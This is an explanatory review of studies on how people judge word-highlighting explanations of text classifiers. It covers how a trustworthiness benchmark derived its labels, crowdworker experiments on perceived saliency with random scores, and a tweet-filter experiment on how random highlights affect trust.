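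Nguyen Tung and colleagues illustrate an untrustworthy prediction with an Amazon review of a book. The reviewer liked the back cover but, halfway through, finds the book too slow and will give up if it doesn't improve soon. A BERT-based classifier correctly classifies the review as negative with probability 0.999. However, the words LIME ranks as most important include "back", "the", "anything" and "through", which the researchers consider unrelated to either class.

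They then edited this review and a positive review of a part for a garage door opener:

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Book review | 0.999 |
| Book review with some of the unrelated words deleted | 0.070 |
| Book review with ten highlighted words replaced by synonyms | 0.999 |
| Garage door review | 0.010 |
| Garage door review with "back", "through" and "anything" inserted | 0.928 |

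The deletions are the strongest evidence for the researchers' verdict. The complaints about slowness and giving up remain, and a person would still call the review negative, but the classifier now labels it positive. The last row suggests that the same words can also push a favourable review towards "negative".

It is less clear what the classifier has learned. LIME calculates its scores by deleting words, so another deletion mainly confirms that LIME described this classifier correctly and doesn't explain why the classifier depends on those words. The researchers also replaced "back" with "end", "anything" with "whatsoever" and "through" with "by", and the probability did not change. They conclude that a prediction can be robust and still untrustworthy. But if the classifier had learned that "back" and "through" signal a bad review, replacing them should have weakened the prediction much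 as deleting them did. The result also fits a classifier that responds to something the synonyms preserve, such as the negation in "not seen him CLEAN anything", which is part of the complaint in this review.

The garage door edits replaced existing words, so they are not quite insertions either. "Back" replaced "garage", "through" replaced "with", and "anything" replaced "it", so in one sentence a replacement part would now "make anything a better value". The researchers write that the meaning stays the same, but the sentence is now slightly garbled, and some of the effect could come from the garbling or from the removed words.

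The ten replaced words also include "BUT", "slow" and "not", which LIME had highlighted as evidence for "negative". Most readers would accept at least "slow" as a reason to call a book review negative. So the explanation contains both sensible and odd words, and whether a reader rejects it may depend on how much weight they give the scores.

### Do people reject a prediction when unrelated words score higher?

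Nguyen Tung and colleagues noticed that their three participants considered the importance scores, often judging a prediction untrustworthy if unrelated words had significantly higher scores. They mention this in one sentence of their dataset description and, despite the word "significantly", report no count or statistical test to support it.

The observation is plausible, but "often" could mean that many of the rejected explanations gave a high score to an unrelated word, or that participants rejected many of the explanations that did so. Suppose that 60 of the 245 explanations gave the highest score to an unrelated word, and that the participants rejected 15 of these and four others. Anyone reading the 19 rejected explanations would notice that most had this supposed fault, yet the participants would have accepted 45 of the 60 explanations that had it. Determining whether high-scoring unrelated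 words lead to rejection therefore requires looking at the accepted explanations too.

Testing this also requires an independent judgement of which words are unrelated, because people who reject a prediction may call a word unrelated if they already dislike the explanation. A proper test would have one group rate the words without seeing any scores and another group judge the explanations. Even then, 19 rejections from six datasets would give only a rough answer.

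The remark matters because the researchers' automated trust check relies on the same idea, comparing the scores of related and unrelated words. The rest of their benchmark cannot confirm this idea, because the annotators who labeled that data were doing different tasks.

### Where the other 7,841 labels come from

The published benchmark has 8,086 labels from five sources:

| Material | What people did | Labels | Share |
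|---|---|---|---|
| Six public datasets | Judged predictions with scored explanations as trustworthy or not | 245 | 3% |
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | Guessed the classifier's output from a text with highlighted words | 358 | 4% |
| Posts about mental health | Marked phrases that justify a class | 1,945 | 24% |
| Posts that may contain hate speech | Marked words that justify a class | 3,306 | 41% |
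| Software issue reports | Rated scored explanations on four criteria | 2,232 | 28% |

Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge that the borrowed studies do not label trustworthiness directly. They inferred the labels with a different rule for each kind of data.

The 358 labels in the second row derive from a crowdsourcing experiment in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018; not Nguyen Tung). Workers saw a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted, guessed what the classifier had predicted, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The instructions warned them that the classifier was sometimes wrong. Five workers judged each item, giving 7,200 guesses about posts on Christianity and atheism and 8,100 about film reviews. This task is forward simulation, and the workers were not asked about trust.

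Nguyen Tung and colleagues kept the cases in which the classifier was correct. They counted a worker's correct guess with a confidence of 4 or 5 as a vote for "trustworthy", and a confident wrong guess or an unconfident correct one as a vote for "untrustworthy". This rule doesn't cover a confidence of 3, although most workers chose 3 or 4. It produced 311 trustworthy predictions and 47 untrustworthy ones.

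This rule has some merit, because workers should guess wrong or feel unsure if the highlighted words point the wrong way. Nguyen found signs of this in the newsgroup posts. For correct predictions of one of the two classes, workers did slightly worse when the highlighted words had more influence on the classifier. Nguyen suspects that the classifier had picked up spurious features and that these confused the workers.

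Workers could read the text as well as the highlighting. When ten random words were highlighted, they still correctly guessed the classifier's output for 66% of the newsgroup posts it got right, compared with 51% of those it got wrong. Many of them probably ignored the highlighting and named the newsgroup the post seemed to come from, so a "trustworthy" label may mean only that the post was clear.

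For film reviews, Nguyen also replaced some of the ten words chosen by a gradient method with random ones. This comes closer to a test of unrelated words than anything in the 245 direct verdicts. Workers guessed 91% of the classifier's correct predictions with no words replaced, 84% with two replaced, and 69% with eight replaced. Their average confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.3. Random words made the explanations less useful, and more of them did more harm, but an explanation made up mostly of random words can still lead to a confident correct guess and count as trustworthy under the rule.

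**Marked words.** Almost two thirds of the benchmark comes from two datasets in which annotators marked the words or phrases that justified a class. They never saw an explanation of a classifier's prediction. Nguyen Tung and colleagues produced the explanations afterwards and calculated

precision = number of top words that the annotators had marked ÷ number of top words

They labelled the prediction trustworthy if the precision was at least 0.5. For a ten-word explanation, at least five of the words had to be among those marked.

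Under this rule, if the annotators marked only four words in a short post, no ten-word explanation can have a precision above 0.4, so the prediction is untrustworthy whatever the classifier did. The rule also ignores the scores. If "Tuesday" has a score of 0.60 and five marked words have 0.01 each, the prediction still counts as trustworthy, although the three participants reportedly rejected explanations like this. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the importance of words in these datasets as "equivalent".

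In CAMS, the mental health dataset, the rule labels 739 of 1,945 predictions (38%) untrustworthy, compared with 8% of the direct verdicts. The CAMS classifier was only 40% accurate, so it may well have relied on worse words even when it was right. But the rule could also account for some of the gap, and there is no way to separate the two causes using the labels.

**Ratings of software issues.** The last group of labels comes closer to a judgement of scored explanations. The classifier reads reports that users and developers file about a software project, and decides whether each report describes a bug. Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, published the plan of the study before carrying it out. Raters see the most important words both as a bar chart and as highlighting in the text, with stronger colours for higher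 scores. They give each explanation +1, 0 or −1 on four criteria:

- Related: the important words have a clear relationship with the prediction.
- Unambiguous: no word has a mixed meaning, or all words appear in their correct meaning.
- Contextual: the important words are related to each other.
- Insightful: the explanation gives an idea of how the classifier works.

Three researchers from the project then rated LIME and SHAP explanations for 3,090 issue reports. SHAP is a related method, and the version used here can score whole phrases. Total scores across the four criteria could range from −4 to 4. The median was 2.00 for LIME and 2.67 for SHAP, so the raters judged most of the explanations favorably.

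LIME did almost as well as SHAP on relatedness and insight. When its explanations fell short, it was mostly because they were ambiguous and, to a lesser degree, because the words did not fit together. In one report, a request for better ZIP file support, LIME highlighted "cryptic". The report was about encryption, but "cryptic" described an error message. A reader who saw the word in a list could easily connect it with encryption and overestimate its relevance. In another report, LIME's top four words were "it", "same", "create" and "connection", which could mean almost anything without their sentences.

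This complaint differs from the one about "back" and "through". An ambiguous word may be closely related to the class in one of its meanings, and a word that looks irrelevant alone can make sense as part of a phrase. To the extent that the 2,232 labels reflect the total rating, some explanations with unfavorable labels will have failed because their words lacked context, not because the classifier used unrelated words.

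The raters' agreement was also below the level that researchers usually regard as satisfactory. They discussed why and found that one reason was how they had used the scores. Two raters had considered all ten words or phrases, and they held a silly word against the explanation even if its score was tiny. The third had treated the list as a ranking and ignored the low-scoring items if the first three already explained the prediction, which fits the remark about the three participants. This rater gave higher marks, since the bottom of the list tends to be more random. People can evidently follow either approach, even after the same tutorial.

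After rating thousands of reports, the raters advised against trusting small studies of explanations. They had rated enough for general trends to show despite the disagreements. The 245 direct verdicts also came from three people, and a majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict.

### How the procedure can affect the verdict

Asking annotators to guess first has a clear advantage because it commits them to a reading of the text before the explanation can influence them. In the issue study, about 20% of the classifier's wrong predictions received an average total above 3 out of 4, and the raters concluded that explanations can, to some extent, lead people to accept a wrong label.

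The disadvantage is that annotators who have just guessed the class already have their own reasons for it. Someone who called the book review negative because of "too slow" and "give up" will look for those words in the explanation. If the classifier used a different but equally valid clue, the annotator may see it as unrelated. The verdict then depends on whether the classifier's reasons match the annotator's, which is a narrower question than whether they are good. An annotator who had not yet chosen a class might be more willing to consider how an unexpected word could matter.

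Because only correct predictions with correct guesses were kept, the annotators had always just learned that the classifier agreed with them, which may have made them more lenient. The issue study offers some support for this, since its raters gave higher marks to explanations of correct predictions. They were particularly harsh when the classifier had missed a real bug, perhaps because the text plainly contradicted the explanation. But explanations of wrong predictions may also simply be worse, so the ratings do not prove that agreement makes people lenient. The 245 direct verdicts cannot be used to test this because they include no cases of disagreement.

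Nguyen found that wrong predictions revealed the most about an explanation, because workers could not fall back on the true class. In one film review that the classifier wrongly labeled positive, the highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", which it had learned to associate with positive reviews, and most workers guessed wrong. A developer would like to know whether people reject explanations more often when the classifier has made a mistake, but cannot learn this from labels that cover only correct predictions.

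The annotators' expectations are harder to assess. In the earlier project, the researchers labelled the predictions themselves to test the hypothesis that a prediction is trustworthy if the words in its explanation are related in meaning to the predicted class. People who believe this will be suspicious of unrelated words, so a match between their labels and the hypothesis is weak evidence that other readers judge the same way. The three participants in the later project received training. If that training included the researchers' definition of plausible reasoning, it may be partly why the participants rejected high-scoring unrelated words.

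Raters who know a hypothesis don't always give ratings that support it. The researchers who rated the software issues had predicted that explanations would be better for correctly identified bugs than for correctly identified non-bugs, but found no significant difference. They had also predicted that SHAP's explanations would be rated higher than LIME's, and they were, but the raters could recognise SHAP from its phrases, and the ratings of one of the three showed no difference between the methods. Annotators who didn't know the relatedness hypothesis and wrote down a reason for each rejection would provide better evidence about unrelated words than either set of direct verdicts.

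## Sentences with random importance scores: what readers take the scores to mean

To reject a prediction because an unrelated word has a high score, people must first understand the score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people understand scores shown as shades of red. They found that a word's perceived importance also depends on factors unrelated to its score, including how many letters it has.

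### Why the researchers made the scores up

The main experiment used 150 short sentences from online reviews. Schuff and colleagues presented them as inputs to a sentiment classifier and coloured the words red, darker for higher scores. Fifty crowdworkers each saw all 150 sentences in a random order and rated one randomly chosen word per sentence, on a scale from 1 to 7, for how important they thought it was "to the model". This produced 7,500 ratings.

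The colours represented random numbers, not scores from a classifier. Each worker saw different scores, so the same full stop might be dark red for one person and almost white for another. The researchers used random scores to cover all the shades evenly and to include scores that make no sense, because a real model's reasoning may not make sense either.

Random scores also help separate the effect of a word's meaning from the effect of its colour. In a real explanation, "dreadful" usually has a high score, so a worker who ignored the colours and rated words by their meaning would look like a careful reader. When the scores are random, a word's meaning is unrelated to its colour, so any link between meaning and ratings must come from the workers.

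The same person should give two words in the same shade of red about the same rating from 1 to 7, whatever the words are, though no single rating is correct for a given shade. The analysis tests for departures from this rule.

### How the analysis separates the colour from everything else

The researchers used a generalised additive mixed model. It treats each rating as the visible result of a hidden, continuous sense of importance, which is a sum of separate effects:

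hidden importance = effect of colour + effect of word length + effect of sentence length + … + adjustment for this rater + adjustment for this sentence

Each effect is a curve fitted to the data, so it can rise, fall or bend. Adjusting for the rater keeps someone who gives everything high marks from distorting the curves. The full model also lets factors interact, since word length might matter more for darkly shaded words than for lightly shaded ones.

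Cut-off points then convert the hidden value into a rating. In this experiment they were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22. A hidden value of 4 lies between the third and fourth cut-offs, so it becomes a rating of 4, and a value of 6 becomes a rating of 5. The hidden value has to rise by about two units to move the rating up by one.

Finally, a significance test for each factor asks whether its curve differs from a flat line by more than chance would explain. Six factors passed:

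| Factor | Effect on the importance rating |
|---|---|
| Colour | Rises as the red gets darker, except near the darkest shades |
| Word length | Rises up to about eight characters, then falls |
| Sentence length | Falls as the sentence gets longer |
| Sentiment of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words, lowest for slightly positive ones |
| Rank of the colour in its sentence | Falls as more of the other words are darker |
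| Order of presentation | Rises over the course of the 150 sentences |

A word's frequency in the language, its position in the sentence, its capitalisation and its grammatical role made no significant difference.

Colour had by far the largest effect, with a fitted curve that covered a much wider range than the others. The evidence for its effect was also the strongest, with a test statistic of 729, while none of the other five exceeded 5. So the workers mostly based their ratings on the scores. Schuff and colleagues write that people "often" misinterpret explanations, which is true in the sense that many ratings are slightly off, but the experiment doesn't show people routinely mistaking an unimportant word for an important one.

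The distortions seem to have different causes. Ratings probably rise with word length at first because a longer word has a larger coloured box around it. The researchers could not fully explain why ratings fall again after eight characters. Sentence length and rank matter because people compare the shades in front of them instead of judging each one against a fixed scale. One worker counted four levels of highlighting in a sentence, saw that the word in question had the third darkest, and gave it a 3.

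The order effect may arise because workers hold back at first to leave room for more extreme cases. It had not levelled off after 150 sentences. This is a concern when annotators judge hundreds of explanations in a row, because if their sense of a "high" score drifts, they could judge the same explanation differently at different times.

A word's sentiment is the factor most relevant to how readers judge scores on unrelated words. When two words were the same shade of red, workers rated the emotionally strong one as more important to the classifier than the neutral one. Their ratings partly reflected which words they would have used to classify the text themselves. Readers may therefore discount a high score on an unrelated word and be less alarmed by it than they should be.

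### German sentences and real scores

To see whether the results would hold in another setting, the researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings. The scores were still random, but the sentences were longer and the classifier supposedly checked facts. Colour, word length, sentence length and order again had significant effects. This time, however, ratings stopped rising about halfway through the experiment, the effect of word length levelled off at about 15 characters instead of reversing after eight, and the rank of the colour no longer mattered.

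New effects also appeared. Words entirely in capitals scored 1.91 units higher on the hidden scale than lower-case words, though this estimate is very uncertain (standard error 0.96). Words with an initial capital scored 0.41 higher. One step in the German ratings is about 1.7 units, so full capitals raised a rating by about one point out of seven and an initial capital by about a quarter of a point. Grammatical role also mattered. Expressions of time such as "today" scored 1.70 units above punctuation marks of the same colour, and numerals 1.39 above. A person checking a fact would look at dates and quantities, so these workers too may have mixed in their own idea of what was important.

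A third experiment replaced the random numbers with real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. Sixty new participants rated 150 new review sentences, 50 of them with the usual colours and the rest with two other displays. With the usual colours, word length and rank again had significant effects, and word frequency did for the first time. Sentence length and order had no significant effect.

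Sentiment had no significant effect either, although it came close (p = 0.06). This display received only 3,000 ratings, compared with 7,500 in the first experiment, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, the evidence that readers discount neutral words comes mainly from one experiment and is weaker than the evidence about word length.

### The colour of the next word

People read some neighbouring words as a unit, such as "New York" in "headquartered in New York", but an attribution explanation scores "New" and "York" separately. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the colour of one word changes the perceived importance of the word beside it.

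The researchers used 150 sentences from Wikipedia, asked the same question as before, and told participants that the model was separating facts from non-facts. Sixty-four people rated words with random scores, and another 36 rated words with SHAP scores from a real model. The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, like "ice hockey".

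With random scores, they found two opposite effects:

- Inside a phrase, the colour of the word on the left spread to the rated word. If "New" was darker than "York", people rated "York" as more important than its own colour warranted. This happened only when "York" had a medium shade. The researchers call this assimilation.
- Outside a phrase, a darker neighbour on either side made the rated word seem less important. This is contrast, as when a grey square looks paler next to a black one.

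Inside a phrase, the word on the right had no significant effect. Jacovi and colleagues borrow an explanation from psychology, where researchers have found that people tend to assimilate when they attend to an overall structure and to contrast when they attend to details. A familiar phrase may draw attention to the overall structure, while an unrelated neighbour may draw attention to the details.

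The effects were small. The fitted values span about one unit of the hidden scale for the left neighbour in a phrase, 0.6 units for an unrelated left neighbour and 0.3 for an unrelated right one. If a rating step is about two units wide, as in the first experiment with reviews, the largest effect corresponds to about half a point out of seven.

The evidence for the exact pattern is also fairly weak. The effect inside phrases was only just significant (p = 0.04), and it was not significant under one alternative measure of how often words occur together (p = 0.08). The pattern changed with SHAP scores. Only the right neighbour inside a phrase had a significant effect, with assimilation for pale words and contrast for medium ones, and the fitted values ranged over about 2.5 units. The researchers suspect the pattern changed because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other,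 unlike random scores. They describe their study as a "proof of existence", which seems right, since it shows that neighbouring words can affect how people read a score, but we can't yet predict the direction of the effect for a given explanation.

The Wikipedia data also provide a check on the earlier results. This table shows which factors had a significant effect, apart from the score itself, when the explanation used ordinary colours:

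| Factor | English reviews, random | German sentences, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of presentation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank of the score | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
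| Capitalisation | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not tested | not tested |

Only word length mattered every time. Much the same researchers ran all five experiments, mostly with crowdworkers, so these are not independent replications.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

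Long words may seem more important because their red boxes are bigger. In their third experiment, Schuff and colleagues tested a remedy that replaced the coloured text with a bar chart, giving each word's bar a separate area of the same width. The effect of word length disappeared. Ratings also fell by about 0.6 units overall, or roughly a third of a point.

Their other remedy kept the colours but adjusted them. The researchers used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important each word would seem in its sentence, then compared that prediction with the one for the same score in a fixed reference context. The software made a word paler if it would seem too important and darker if it would not seem important enough. It repeated this many times, because changing one word's colour changes the rank of the others. In "many thanks 2scompany …", it made "thanks" paler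 and everything else darker.

There is no correct rating for a given score, so the correction can only make equal scores look equal. For their reference context, the researchers chose the one with the median predicted importance among 10,001 random contexts. It happened to be a word of about 25 characters in a four-word sentence.

The researchers report that the correction removed the order effect, and ratings with corrected colours did stay flat throughout the experiment. But the order effect was not significant with ordinary colours in this experiment either (p = 0.26), so it's unclear how much there was to remove. The correction also replaced the effect of word length with a different one that the researchers call equally distorting.

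Neither remedy made people's readings more accurate in every respect. With ordinary colours, three factors other than the score significantly affected those readings. With bars there were four, because word length no longer mattered but order and position in the sentence did. With corrected colours there were six, including sentence length, sentiment and capitalisation. Some of these differences may be noise. For example, the effect of order did not differ significantly between bars and ordinary colours.

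People may also dislike the more accurate display. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts sorted 1,000 research articles by type of study, with help from a classifier and its attention weights, which are numbers inside a neural network that some researchers treat as importance scores. The experts rated how helpful the highlighted words were from 1 to 5. For systematic reviews, the average rating was 2.58 with coloured backgrounds and 1.75 with bars under the words. Bars also caused the most frustration of any display. This evidence is limited, because there were only five experts and they didn't find the highlights very helpful in any display. But it suggests that if developers switch to bars for accuracy, people might not want to use the explanations.

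### Do readers imagine a human-like reasoner?

The effect of word length is probably visual, but the effect of sentiment needs another explanation, and Schuff and colleagues suggest two. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by what one already believes instead of by its logic. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, illustrate it with two arguments. If all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. If all cats are animals, and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. Both are logically valid, but people call the first invalid more often because it clashes with what they know about birds.

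The other suggestion is anthropomorphic bias, in which people understand the classifier by analogy with their own minds. They would never use a full stop to decide whether a review is positive, so they assume the classifier wouldn't either.

A worker who gives a dark red full stop a low rating may be picturing a human-like reader, or may have swapped a hard question (how important was this to the model?) for an easier one (how important is it to me?) without picturing anything. The ratings can't be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

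The eight optional worker comments that Schuff and colleagues published from the first experiment are more informative. One worker gave a red full stop a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. The worker overruled a displayed score for a token that looked unrelated to the class. Most of the other comments compare shades or discuss words with little or no colour.

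Only two comments go further and try to explain what the model was doing. A worker who saw almost no colour on a surname wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". Another rated the "it" in "took care of it" and pointed out that the word means nothing outside the phrase. Because the spaces between the words had no colour, this worker concluded that the AI must be judging "it" separately. The inference was reasonable, but the colours were random. The eight comments came from five workers, none of whom suggested that the colours might be random. Because the researchers picked these comments as examples, they show that readers can invent reasons for random scores, but not how often they do.

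Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed social science research on how people explain things to each other and argued that they bring biases and social expectations to the process. Drawing on that review, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish causal attribution, which is working out what led to a decision, from social attribution, which is ascribing intentions to whoever made it. In a well-known 1944 experiment, people who watched moving geometric shapes described them as having emotions and intentions. Similarly, someone who notices that a translation program always makes "doctor" masculine may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men.

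According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people can read highlighted words in at least two ways. They may take the words as a summary, assuming that the classifier first picked out the useful parts of the text and then based its decision on them. Or they may take the words as evidence, assuming that the classifier decided first and then pointed to some supporting words. If "Tuesday" is at the top of the list for a negative review, people who see a summary may conclude that the classifier overlooked the complaints, while people who see evidence may conclude that it offered a ridiculous argument. LIME's score for "Tuesday" supports neither conclusion, because it describes only how the probability tends to change when the word is missing.

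Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned the idea of projection into a formula. They propose that people start by expecting the AI to decide as they would, then compare its explanation with the one they would have given themselves:

P(class, given the explanation) ∝ P(class, before the explanation) × exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

Here similarity is how closely the explanation matches the one the reader would give for that class, and λ sets how much a mismatch counts. Yang and colleagues tested the formula on 89 photographs with highlighted regions, and its predictions correlated at 0.86 with what people thought the AI had seen.

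Participants in that experiment didn't read any text, but the theory can be applied to a review. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the classifier will say "negative", and let λ be 3. The explanation highlights "wonderfully", which has a similarity of 0.8 to the reader's own explanation for "positive" and 0.1 to the one for "negative". The probability of "positive" then rises from 30% to about 78%. If the explanation highlights "Tuesday" instead, with a similarity of 0.05 to both, the probability stays at 30%, because an unrelated word doesn't change what the reader already believed. The formula has no term for how strange an explanation seems, so it predicts what people think the AI decided but not whether they approve of the explanation.

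Clear explanations can overcome these prior beliefs. González and colleagues asked people to predict the answers of a question-answering model trained to follow a silly rule, picking the first place in a passage where the last word of the question appeared. Without highlighting, people predicted the model's answer 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's actual choice after every question. When the ten words ranked most important by gradient were highlighted, they predicted the model's answer 69% of the time and gave the true one only 6% of the time. This is a favourable case, since highlighting in such a task can mark the answer itself.

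People have the same difficulty with newer systems that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took reasoning texts on school maths problems from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, deleted one sentence at a time, and checked whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people then had to pick which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

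In an example about a runner, the model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that mattered for this statement was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Readers would have called that sentence unrelated if they had seen it at the top of a list of importance scores. Most would probably pick the earlier sentence that gave the distance as the important one.

### Ratings of importance are not verdicts on the explanation

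None of the colouring experiments asked people whether an explanation was convincing. In the experiments by Schuff and colleagues, the rating screen showed a sentence, its colours and a question about one word, but not the class that the classifier had supposedly predicted. Workers therefore could not have judged whether the highlighted words were good reasons for the prediction.

Two readers who give a dark red full stop the same low rating may therefore reach opposite verdicts. One might think that the classifier can't have relied on punctuation and accept the prediction, while the other might think that the explanation is nonsense. A third reader who rates the full stop 7 has read the score correctly and may be the most likely of the three to reject the prediction. Reading scores more accurately could therefore make people reject more explanations, though no one has tested this with the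 corrected displays.

People can also see which words mattered and still feel that they have no explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes interviews and feedback on explanations of fake-review detection, in which the great majority of participants disliked word highlighting. Their main complaint was that it didn't connect the words to any reasoning, and they suggested adding notes to explain why particular words mattered.

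González and colleagues came closer to measuring rejection in a second experiment. People compared highlighted explanations from two question-answering models and chose the better model. When one model was good and the other followed the silly rule, people chose correctly 89% of the time with gradient highlighting and 95% with integrated gradients. When the weaker model was mediocre, they chose correctly 85% of the time with gradient highlighting but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is barely better than guessing.

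The researchers also asked participants how the worse model was likely to fail. In the comparison where participants could only guess which model was worse with integrated gradients, they complained in half of their answers that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% of answers with gradient highlighting. They noticed the odd words but couldn't use them to identify the worse model. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients described the models more faithfully. If it did, the participants were objecting to accurate explanations.

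## A filter for offensive tweets: what randomly highlighted words do to trust

People who find an explanation unconvincing may still follow the classifier's advice. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) studied both reactions in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They gave people a filter for offensive tweets, some versions of which highlighted words at random. The random highlights lowered trust in a filter that was right about three quarters of the time. Any highlighting slightly lowered trust in a nearly perfect filter, but highlighting made no difference to trust in a filter that was almost always wrong.

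### Nine versions of the filter

Participants imagined that they ran the social media accounts of a company with customers aged 15 to 20. They sorted 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive without help, then sorted 15 "very similar" tweets while seeing the filter's verdict. The second set was the same tweets in a new order, so the researchers could see which answers changed. Of the 327 participants, 286 finished the survey and passed an attention check. Each participant saw one of nine versions, which combined three classifiers with three kinds of highlighting.

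The accurate classifier, a convolutional network, got 97% of the test tweets right. The bad one was the same kind of network trained with the two labels swapped, and it got 3% right. The medium classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word. The researchers deliberately made it worse by rounding every weight to +1 or −1, so its output depended only on whether more words pointed to "offensive" or to "not offensive". It got 76% right, which meant three to four mistakes in each set of 15 tweets.

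The filter highlighted either four words in a tweet or none, and tweets averaged 14 to 15 words. For the networks, a program called L2X chose the faithful highlights by estimating which words carried the most information about the prediction. For the medium classifier, all the words that supported the predicted label counted equally, so the researchers picked four of those at random, according to Papenmeier's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making* (2019). For the random highlights, they picked any four words in the tweet.

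The researchers measured trust in two ways. First, a 19-item questionnaire covered the filter's reliability and predictability, but also the participant's attitude to its developers and general willingness to trust automation. Second, the researchers took it as a sign of trust when a participant classified a tweet correctly and then switched to the filter's wrong answer. Because a better filter offers fewer chances to do this, they divided the number of switches by the number of chances.

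### What people reported

| Classifier | Highlights | Trust | Perceived understanding | Perceived predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (97%) | Faithful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Medium (76%) | Faithful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Bad (3%) | Faithful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
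| | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

All answers were on five-point scales. Someone who chose the middle option throughout would get a trust score slightly below 3 because of the way Papenmeier scored the negatively worded items.

The clearest effect is in the medium group, where random highlights lowered trust by 0.4 points and perceived understanding by 0.8, compared with no highlights. Faithful highlights made almost no difference. Neither kind of highlight raised trust in any classifier in the table noticeably above its level without highlights.

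The evidence that highlights lowered trust in the accurate classifier is weaker. Papenmeier and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0056 to allow for multiple comparisons. A t-test on the published averages gives about 0.001 when comparing random highlights with none in the medium group. For the accurate classifier, it gives 0.008 for faithful highlights and 0.012 for random ones. Their rank-based test may give somewhat different values, but the result for the accurate classifier needs replication more than the result for the medium group.

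They attribute both effects to violated expectations. People assume that the filter reasons more or less as they do, and highlights show them that it doesn't. When an accurate filter has no highlights, people see nothing to object to. The medium filter already disappoints people with its visible mistakes, and random highlights disappoint them again, whereas faithful ones at least hint at why it went wrong.

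The tweets may also help explain why faithful highlights did no better than random ones for the accurate classifier. About half of the tweets were inoffensive, and it is hard to say which words make a tweet inoffensive. For example, one tweet in the dataset reports how a smuggler helped fighters along the "Jihadi Highway". A filter could correctly pass it and faithfully highlight "explains" or "along", but a reader would probably find those words as arbitrary as four random ones.

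### Why accuracy mattered more than the highlights

Without highlights, trust was a full point lower for the bad classifier than for the accurate one. Random highlights lowered trust by at most 0.4 points. But the effect of accuracy depends on which classifiers are compared, and hardly anyone would use a filter that is wrong 97% of the time. Between the accurate and medium classifiers, trust without highlights also fell by about 0.4 points. So among filters that someone might use, random highlights lowered trust about as much as a 21-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

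The design must also have made the filter's mistakes unusually easy to see, because participants had already classified every tweet and the researchers used only tweets whose original annotators all agreed. The predictability ratings suggest that people judged the filter mainly by whether it agreed with them. They rated the bad classifier about a point less predictable than the accurate one, even though it nearly always gave the opposite answer and so was in principle just as predictable.

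Other experiments also find that visible performance strongly affects trust. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's trust in it, and their willingness to follow its predictions, more than its confidence did. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to judge job applicants with help from an AI system, and gave half of the participants explanations. Inaccurate scores lowered trust, and violated expectations fully accounted for this effect in their statistical analysis.

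The crowdworkers who compared the newsgroup classifiers had no such track record, and they relied heavily on the explanations. A moderator can see part of the filter's track record, because only some of its mistakes are obvious. Implausible highlights probably matter most for the less obvious mistakes, which the tweet experiment largely left out.

### How uninformative were the random words?

The researchers checked the faithful highlights with a version of the sufficiency test. They cut each test tweet down to its highlighted words and recorded how often the classifier still predicted the same class. The accurate classifier did so 98% of the time with four chosen words and 74% of the time with four random words. With one word instead of four, the figures were 97% and 58%.

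Guessing would reproduce about 50% of the predictions, so the result with four random words is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. This is unsurprising because the tweets are so short. If a tweet had 14 words and only one of them mattered, four random picks would include it 29% of the time, and guessing on the rest would bring the total to about 64%. The actual figure is higher, presumably because many tweets contain more than one word that matters.

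The ten sets of tweets also varied widely around this average. For the accurate classifier, random words reproduced 53% of the predictions in the two worst sets and 93% in the best, so participants who saw the best set had "random" highlights nearly as informative as the faithful ones. The experiment therefore probably underestimates the effect of completely uninformative highlights.

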